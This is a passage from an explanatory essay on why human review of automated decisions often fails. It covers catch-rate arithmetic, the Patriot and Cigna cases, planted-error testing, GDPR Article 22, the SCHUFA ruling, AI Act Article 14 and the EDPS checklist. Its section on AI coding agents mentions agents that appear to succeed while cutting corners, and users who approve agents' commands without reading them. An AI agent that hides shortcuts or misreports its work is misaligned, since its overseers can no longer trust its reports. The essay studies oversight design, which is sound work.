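*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*).

Here *π* is the machine's failure rate, *φ* describes how fast people learn from its failures, and *γ* describes how fast their skill fades. If *φ* is ten times *γ*, people must do 50% of cases themselves when the machine fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. The figures depend on rates that are hard to measure. The effect disappears if checking a correct output teaches as much as diagnosing a failure, though this seems unlikely for someone who clicks through a long list of correct outputs.

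When a machine improves, fewer errors can get through even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If a machine is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, 300 errors get through in 100,000 outputs. If a better machine is wrong 0.1% of the time and reviewers catch only 40% of its errors, 60 get through. Even if reviewers stopped checking, only 100 would. A tenfold drop in the machine's error rate can therefore increase the number of missed errors only if reviewers previously caught more than 90% of them, or if the organisation uses the better machine for many more cases.

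The greater danger is that managers won't notice when review fails. Naito points out that an institution observes only the errors that its reviewers catch. If the machine's error rate stays at 1% but reviewers' catch rate falls from 70% to 35%, undetected errors per 100,000 outputs rise from 300 to 650. Recorded errors fall from 700 to 350, which looks like progress.

### Too little time to say no

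Some reviewers have no realistic chance to check. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery's software classifies what the radar detects, and in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it. Cummings wrote in an earlier paper on decision support that operators had ten seconds to veto.

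The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. That was hardly long enough to find out whether the software was right. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile coming towards them, and the aircraft didn't answer the battery's electronic identification signal. The crew also lacked their normal communications link to headquarters, where somebody might have known better. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

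Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, but friendly aircraft were far more common than enemy missiles. A US Defense Science Board task force later counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. Adding the two friendly aircraft they shot makes eleven targets, 18% of which were friendly. A longer veto window would have helped only if operators had also had a way to locate friendly aircraft.

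An organisation can create the same problem outside an emergency by sending reviewers too many cases. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on software at the American health insurer Cigna that flagged claims for tests and treatments that didn't match an approved diagnosis. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors signed more than 300,000 denials, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials at a time.

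At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas at three minutes each they would take 15,000 hours, the full working time of about 44 doctors for those two months. Cigna defended the process, saying it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and applied only after patients had received treatment. The figures don't show how many denials were wrong. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added almost nothing to the software's decision.

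### Pressure to agree

Reviewers who have enough time may still find it easier to agree. In Catalonia, officials use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* used simulated criminal cases and copied the interface of such tools, which has one button to confirm the machine's assessment and another to modify it. The official never has to state her own judgment. Officials agree with RisCanvi 96.8% of the time, although its positive predictive value is only 18%. This doesn't prove they are careless, because most of its assessments may be correct and they may have no better way to predict a crime. But the interface makes it easier to agree than to disagree. Michigan's consultants would have had the same effect by sending every disagreement to a manager.

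Reviewers who often disagree with an AI's recommendations don't necessarily make better decisions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined this in a study of hiring and lending, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). An earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the experiment in detail. In Italy and Germany, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. A third worked alone, a third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers had warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

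The professionals followed the fair and generic AIs equally often. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But rejecting the AI's recommendations didn't remove the bias. Professionals who worked without AI slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and the generic AI led to discrimination against women and Italians.

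Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion (a reluctance to follow machines) rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. In later interviews with 13 of them, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A reviewer who isn't sure whether her job is to prevent discrimination or to find the most profitable applicant can reject half the recommendations and still miss the ones she should reject.

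### Approval prompts for AI agents

AI agents that write software or operate a computer combine several of these problems. Many ask the user for permission before each command or file change. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these prompts.

The figure is equally compatible with users reviewing carefully, since most proposed commands may be harmless, and with users reading nothing. To tell which is happening, a developer would need to know how often users catch harmful commands.

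Anthropic has also reported that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They appear to move from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it. This may be a better use of their attention, but an interruption comes too late to stop a command that deletes something immediately.

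A prompt may also show too little of the task. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a guide to overseeing agents, warns that an agent can appear to succeed while it cuts corners or loses track of important information. A user may understand a command to delete a folder without knowing that the folder holds the only copy of last month's accounts.

Amazon has argued against this kind of repeated approval. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that "Human-in-the-loop isn't necessarily the gold standard" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Brandwine expects that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions will do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. The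 article gives no measurements of people approving agents' actions.

He prefers what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, narrow permissions and a complete record of its actions, and the person who deployed it remains responsible for the result. Hembree notes that Amazon has a commercial interest in this position, since customers can run far more agents if nobody has to approve each action.

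Yet Amazon also requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to The Straits Times. After an outage in December 2025 that involved its AI coding tool Kiro, Amazon said it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, although it blamed the outage on badly configured permissions rather than AI.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A senior engineer who reviews a few changes a day can read the code, ask its author questions and refuse to approve it. Someone who answers a prompt every minute has little chance to do any of this. But the senior engineer's review could become just as cursory if AI tools let junior engineers submit ten times as many changes.

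### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers are checking by giving them wrong outputs on purpose. Airports do this when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images. Because the organisation knows which outputs it planted, it can calculate the share that reviewers catch.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate precisely takes time. If she catches 24 of 40 planted errors, her measured rate is 60%, but her true rate could easily be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. If she reviews 100 outputs a day and 1 in 200 contains a planted error, collecting those 40 takes 80 working days. Pooling several reviewers' results is faster, but it may hide a reviewer who approves everything.

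Planted errors can also improve review. In the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, several attempts to make people more willing to report rare targets failed. Short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked, and the improvement lasted when targets were rare and there was no feedback. Occasional planted errors may be too few to have this effect. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, planting another error in every 200 raises the error rate to only about 0.6%, below the 1% target rate at which people missed 30% of targets. A short daily session with many planted errors might therefore improve attention more, while scattered ones give a more realistic measurement.

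Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct. In the earlier example, planting an error in 5% of cases and paying $10 for each correction would lead reviewers to make half of full effort, at an average cost of 25 cents per case, however accurate the machine becomes. The effort guarantee is a mathematical result that assumes reviewers are self-interested, so it doesn't establish how real reviewers would respond.

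The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past machine errors that somebody corrected. This makes the tests realistic but can't cover kinds of failure nobody has caught yet. The organisation must also ensure that a planted error never takes effect. If a reviewer approves a false order to delete a database, the system must block it and show her what she missed.

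### Giving reviewers better evidence and fewer cases

Better evidence is the most promising remedy when a reviewer can get it, for example by opening a bag at an airport or ordering another medical test. Gathering it takes time in every case, so it makes most sense where the cost condition favours review by a wide margin.

An explanation from the machine is a poor substitute for an independent check, because it comes from the same system as the possible error. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which clinicians shown systematically biased AI predictions were 61.7% accurate, compared with 63.9% when the AI also explained its predictions. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

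Reviewers can gather more evidence on each case if they have fewer cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on mistakes they knew the AI tended to make. The workshops were discussions with a few people and don't show that the preferred methods catch more errors.

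Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* suggests sending people only the cases in which the AI is unsure, but this fails when the AI is confidently wrong. Choosing cases by their consequences avoids that problem. A coding agent could change files in an isolated copy of a project, where anyone can undo its work, and ask for permission only to publish, pay or delete. If this removed 90% of 240 daily prompts, a user with two hours to spend on them would have five minutes for each instead of 30 seconds. The remaining prompts would also be more likely to matter. A developer could plant errors to test whether users actually spend the five minutes.

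Organisations that automate most cases also have to keep their reviewers in practice. Airline pilots sometimes fly by hand for this reason, and a hospital could have radiologists read some scans without the AI. The number of cases reviewers need to stay in practice is uncertain because the formula for it depends on unknown rates.

### Second reviewers and the freedom to reject

Adding a second reviewer may give little extra protection, because two people who look at the same screen tend to overlook the same things, and each may rely on the other. If each missed 40% of errors independently, only 16% would get past both, but more get through when they miss the same ones. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared pairs and individuals in a simulated cockpit with automated aids that sometimes failed. The pairs were as likely as the individuals to miss problems that the automation didn't report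 and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but didn't reduce how often they missed unreported problems.

A second reviewer should therefore work without knowing the first one's decision, and preferably from different evidence. If the first reviewer listens to a heart recording, a colleague who reads the patient's history is more likely to notice something new than one who listens to the same recording. This arrangement follows from the arithmetic, but the cockpit experiment didn't test it.

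Even less direct evidence supports removing penalties for rejection. In a related experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors with automated aids when they expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. That supports judging reviewers by their results, but the experiment didn't compare workplaces that do and don't punish rejections.

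If a reviewer has to justify each rejection in writing, and her manager counts only how many cases she closes, she gains nothing by stopping a doubtful one. An organisation can make approving and rejecting take the same number of steps, and count time spent on a justified doubt as part of the job. As with Toyota's andon cord, a reviewer could put a case on hold without proving that the machine is wrong, as long as somebody then looks for the missing evidence.

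The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study were already free to reject the system's outputs, and they did so partly to favour applicants they preferred. An organisation that encourages rejections therefore needs to check a sample of them too, including rejections of correct outputs.

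## Law and responsibility for the final decision

Outside airports, employers that plant errors to test their reviewers mostly do so by choice. The main laws on automated decisions require a person to be involved, competent or able to intervene, but rarely require evidence that the person catches errors. One way to test these laws is to ask whether an employer would break any of them if its reviewer approved every output.

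### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

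Article 22 therefore doesn't always require a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. If a lender's automated refusals fall under an exception, the lender can send them without human review and have a person review a refusal only if the applicant asks.

The word "solely" also leaves a loophole, because a lender could hire someone to click "confirm" on every refusal. According to the law firm DLA Piper's commentary *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the board of EU data protection authorities has consistently stressed that human involvement must be meaningful and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. A clerk who only clicks "confirm" would fail that test, but it is harder to apply to an experienced loan officer who could refuse to confirm and never does.

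### When a credit score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed the loophole with its 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

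The court held that the score itself was an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also had to affect OQ significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is insufficient. The score therefore played "a determining role", even though the bank made the final decision.

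The judges also noted that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its logic, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't have the information. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions covered it.

Under this reasoning, a reviewer who approves everything gives an organisation little protection, since her record is evidence that the machine's output determines the result. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. The court set no percentage, so it is unclear whether a score would still count as a decision if banks refused, say, 70% of applicants with a low one. The court's argument about the gap in protection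 also relied on three parties being involved. It is weaker when a bank calculates its own scores, because the bank can explain them itself.

A high agreement rate also doesn't prove that nobody is checking. DLA Piper notes that when reviewers almost never override a system, it may be because the system is excellent or because they rely on it too much. To tell which, a court would have to look at what the reviewer did when the system was wrong.

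Article 22 may soon change. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by the Austrian workers' organisation AK Europa, objects that the European Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. Member states seem less keen. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so the final wording is still open.

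### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act specifies what a reviewer must be able to do. It applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including certain systems used in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable those people to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar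 procedure.

The last two abilities are the power to reject and the power to halt. Article 14 doesn't generally require the system to wait for approval, so a veto window or supervision can be enough.

One reviewer who approves everything doesn't put the provider in breach, because the provider has to enable her to intervene but can't make her do it. She may have passed the training, know what automation bias is and have a working override button that she never presses. A regulator could still argue that nobody "effectively" oversees a system whose design leads nearly every reviewer to approve its errors, but the regulator would need evidence about many reviewers.

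The Act also places duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. DLA Piper explains that Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 27, certain deployers must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, and describe how they will carry out oversight.

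*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises this division of duties, arguing that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides whether a reviewer gets 20 cases a day or 2,000. It is also unclear how an inspector could check that a reviewer stayed aware of the bias. Awareness alone doesn't prevent the bias either, since training about it only partly helped in the cockpit experiment by Skitka and colleagues.

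None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Both dates were unchanged in October 2026. Until the duties apply, Article 22 remains the EU's main general rule on human involvement in automated decisions about people.

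### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 requires an approval step in one case. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a watch list, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Requiring two confirmations makes it harder to act on a false match, but it also causes some true matches to be rejected. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of true matches, together they reject nearly 10%. That loss is reasonable when a false match can lead to an innocent person's detention. But a second reviewer adds no protection if both approve everything. "Separately" probably means that neither should rely on the other's answer, but Article 14 doesn't require them to use different evidence, so they may well make the same mistake.

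The requirement also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the uses where a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Twelve false assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes twelve assumptions that often make human oversight look stronger than it is. They include the assumptions that the system will hand over to a person in unusual cases, that explanations improve oversight, and that the operator has the authority to decide.

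Several of its examples involve people who had a formal role but little power. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had too many clients, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group couldn't change how the algorithm was applied.

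The Polish system would have formally satisfied much of Article 14, since advisers could override it. Managers discouraged them from doing so, which would have been the problem under Article 26 because it took away the advisers' authority without changing the software.

An explanation can satisfy the legal duty to help people interpret a system's output and still make an error more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. They chose less accurately when an AI recommended the wrong treatment and added a limited but easily understood explanation.

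The EDPS's most useful proposal in the paper is that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is making the decisions, even though they are left to a person, and apply oversight accordingly. This resembles the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment, though the paper expressly offers no legal interpretation. Its examples were chosen to illustrate how oversight can fail, so they can't show how common such failures are.

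### A checklist that the reviewer could fail

In May 2026, the Supervisor turned these ideas into a self-assessment for EU institutions, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which is much more concrete than Article 14. Institutions use it to check whether operators have a maximum workload for each shift, can oversee the system without doing other tasks at the same time, and have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Under the checklist, high-stakes decisions should also have more than one independent reviewer and a procedure for resolving disagreements between reviewers.

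A reviewer who approves everything would fail some of these checks. The checklist recommends regularly introducing simulated anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. It also recommends testing how operators decide without the system's help, and auditing a fixed share of past decisions, for example 10%. If 1% of 10,000 approved outputs were wrong, a 10% audit would include about ten of the errors. The auditor would find them only if she examined the cases herself instead of just checking that somebody had signed them.

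The checklist suggests tracking both how often operators override the system and how many of its errors they detect, but the override rate is the weaker indicator because a manager could easily turn it into a target. An operator who rejected 5% of those 10,000 outputs at random would seem to be exercising independent judgment, but only about 5 of her 500 rejections would be of wrong outputs. Her error detection rate would show that she was missing most of the system's errors.

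The checklist isn't a formal compliance tool, and an institution doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it. It may still carry some weight because the EDPS, which wrote it, will also enforce the AI Act against EU institutions as the market surveillance authority for the AI systems they use (*Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration*, 2026). According to the checklist, oversight can't make up for a bad system. An institution whose system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should fix the system before putting it into operation.

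### Newer laws in Britain, Arizona and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules, which have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". This wording is better than "solely" alone at covering a reviewer who approves everything, because she can be present without being meaningfully involved. But organisations may now generally make solely automated decisions as long as they inform the person and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. If a lender admits that its reviewer does nothing, it may therefore have to offer an appeal in the UK, but in the EU it might have to stop making decisions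 this way.

Arizona's rule is narrower but imposes a stricter duty. Under House Bill 2175, passed in 2025 and effective from July 2026, a medical director must individually review each claim denial made on medical grounds before the health insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, including software.

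Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds per denial, could hardly have complied with such a rule. The word "individually" prohibits signing denials in batches, and a director can't exercise medical judgment on a file she hasn't opened. A director who opens every file but always agrees with the software is harder to catch, because her signature looks the same whether or not she thought about the case. The law's best feature may be that it applies only to denials. Insurers can still approve claims automatically, which harms no patient and gives directors more time to review possible denials.

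California has considered a similar rule for workers. A first bill, SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have banned employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relied primarily on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to gather and consider other relevant information. A ban on firing decisions made by AI alone reportedly followed in September 2026. How much such a ban achieves depends on whether it also requires this kind of review. If it forbids only decisions made without any human involvement, a manager who confirms every dismissal may be enough to satisfy it. A manager who must look for other evidence, such as a doctor's note that explains a month of low output, has at least a chance of finding an error.

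### Human judgment over weapons

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions, and defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not require a person to approve every shot, although many people think it does. Commanders and operators may exercise their judgment in deciding to activate the weapon in a particular place for a limited time.

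The directive relies more heavily on checks before anyone uses the weapon. The department must test it under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. These checks are closer to a staged release than to an approval step, and they don't depend on an operator's attention in the last few seconds. But they can't anticipate everything. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were established weapons with trained crews. The directive also exempts certain supervised defensive systems from the senior review, including those that protect occupied bases against sudden attacks. Operators of these exempt systems have the least time to think.

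An operator who approves every target could be following the directive if her commander had judged beforehand that anything in that area at that time was a lawful target. Whether this is "appropriate" depends on the circumstances, and the directive deliberately leaves that open. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without an act of Congress.

### Why a named person may matter

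A human reviewer might be worth having even if she rarely improves accuracy, because she can hear an appeal, ask questions that nobody anticipated and give reasons that a court can examine. Unlike a machine, she can also be disciplined or sued if she acts recklessly, and knowing this may make her take more care. If responsibility is spread across a software vendor, a data supplier and three departments, the person harmed may find that each blames the others, as OQ did when SCHUFA referred her to the banks.

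The right to a hearing has some value even when the result doesn't change. Someone who has lost her benefits may reasonably want to explain herself to a person who can understand her, so Article 22's right to contest a decision can protect dignity as well as accuracy. But an official who hears every appeal and rejects them all protects neither. A person who couldn't change anything was of little use to people who dealt with Michigan's powerless staff or received Robodebt's debt notices.

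### Elish and the moral crumple zone

The anthropologist M. C. Elish described the danger of this arrangement in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person becomes a moral crumple zone when they are blamed for the failure of an automated system over which they had only limited control. The blame they absorb protects the system and its makers. Elish also argues, in a passage that the EDPS quotes, that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute. Her example is the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control.

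A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how blame can be divided. An Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS notes that US investigators blamed her distraction but also found that Uber's design didn't adequately ensure that she supervised the car. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

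The driver was only partly a crumple zone, because she could have watched the road and Uber reached a settlement with members of the victim's family. But Uber had given her alone a monotonous job in which people predictably stop paying attention, and only she was convicted.

Blaming operators for mistakes can also make oversight worse. The EDPS points out that operators may be afraid to override a recommendation in case it turns out to be right. If they approve a wrong output, they can say they followed the system, but they have only their own judgment to justify a mistaken override. An organisation that punishes individual mistakes may therefore encourage its operators to approve everything.

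Elish's argument suggests that responsibility should follow control, but it doesn't refute the case for having a responsible person. A reviewer who had half an hour and the full file should answer for ignoring an obvious error. If she had only ten seconds and no file, the manager who set the pace should answer for it instead. The EDPS checklist similarly recommends analysing the causes of failures rather than searching for scapegoats.

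### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, makes a more radical criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies also make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer any complaint about its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

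In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that a judge had considered a commercial risk score, calculated by a secret method, when sentencing him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores, with written warnings about their limits, partly because a score wasn't the determining factor and the judge kept discretion. It didn't require evidence that judges can recognise a wrong score. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU considered how much influence the score actually had and reached the opposite result, although it was applying a different law to a different kind of decision.

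Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for that decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the plan. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this shift from human to institutional oversight promising. The EDPS describes a related proposal by Laux, which would also require organisations to justify each system, publish the results when they test their human oversight, and rotate the people who supervise the system.

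Under Green's rule, a project could not start if a trial showed that its reviewer approved everything and caught no errors. The rule would probably have kept Michigan from introducing its automatic fraud findings, because the computer decided many cases without a reviewer whose work could be tested.

### Objections to requiring proof

Showing that reviewers are highly reliable takes many test cases. If an agency wants to show with 95% confidence that its reviewers catch at least 90% of errors, they would have to catch 29 planted errors in a row, since a group that catches exactly 90% would do this less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Showing a catch rate of 99% would take 299 in a row. A welfare agency can easily arrange 29 test cases, but a hospital worried about a failure it has never seen can't be sure that any of its test cases resemble that failure.

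The proof also becomes outdated. People who know they are in a trial may be more careful than they will be a year later, and a software update can introduce errors that nobody tested for. The EDPS checklist recommends re-evaluating the oversight procedure whenever the system is updated. An approval that expired after a year or a major update would solve most of this problem but add to the cost.

Another objection is that existing human decisions rarely have to pass such a test. If an agency's officials wrongly refuse 10% of applications and a new system with mediocre oversight would wrongly refuse 6%, requiring proof that the oversight works could keep the worse procedure in place. A fairer test would be whether the system and its reviewers together do better than the current procedure, and whether the reviewers improve on the system alone. Green's first requirement, that the agency justify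 using an algorithm at all, allows for that comparison.

Public approval could also become a formality. Few citizens will read a technical report on error rates, and a committee that meets twice a year may approve every plan, just as a tired reviewer approves every output. Green's proposal is designed for governments, which owe the public an explanation. It would be harder to apply to private insurers and employers, which may refuse to publish their methods, as SCHUFA did.

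For most agencies, these objections are reasons to match the amount of proof to the stakes, since a short trial with planted errors is a small burden compared with thousands of wrong decisions. But the person affected may be entitled to a hearing even if appeals seldom change the outcome and might fail a test based on error rates.
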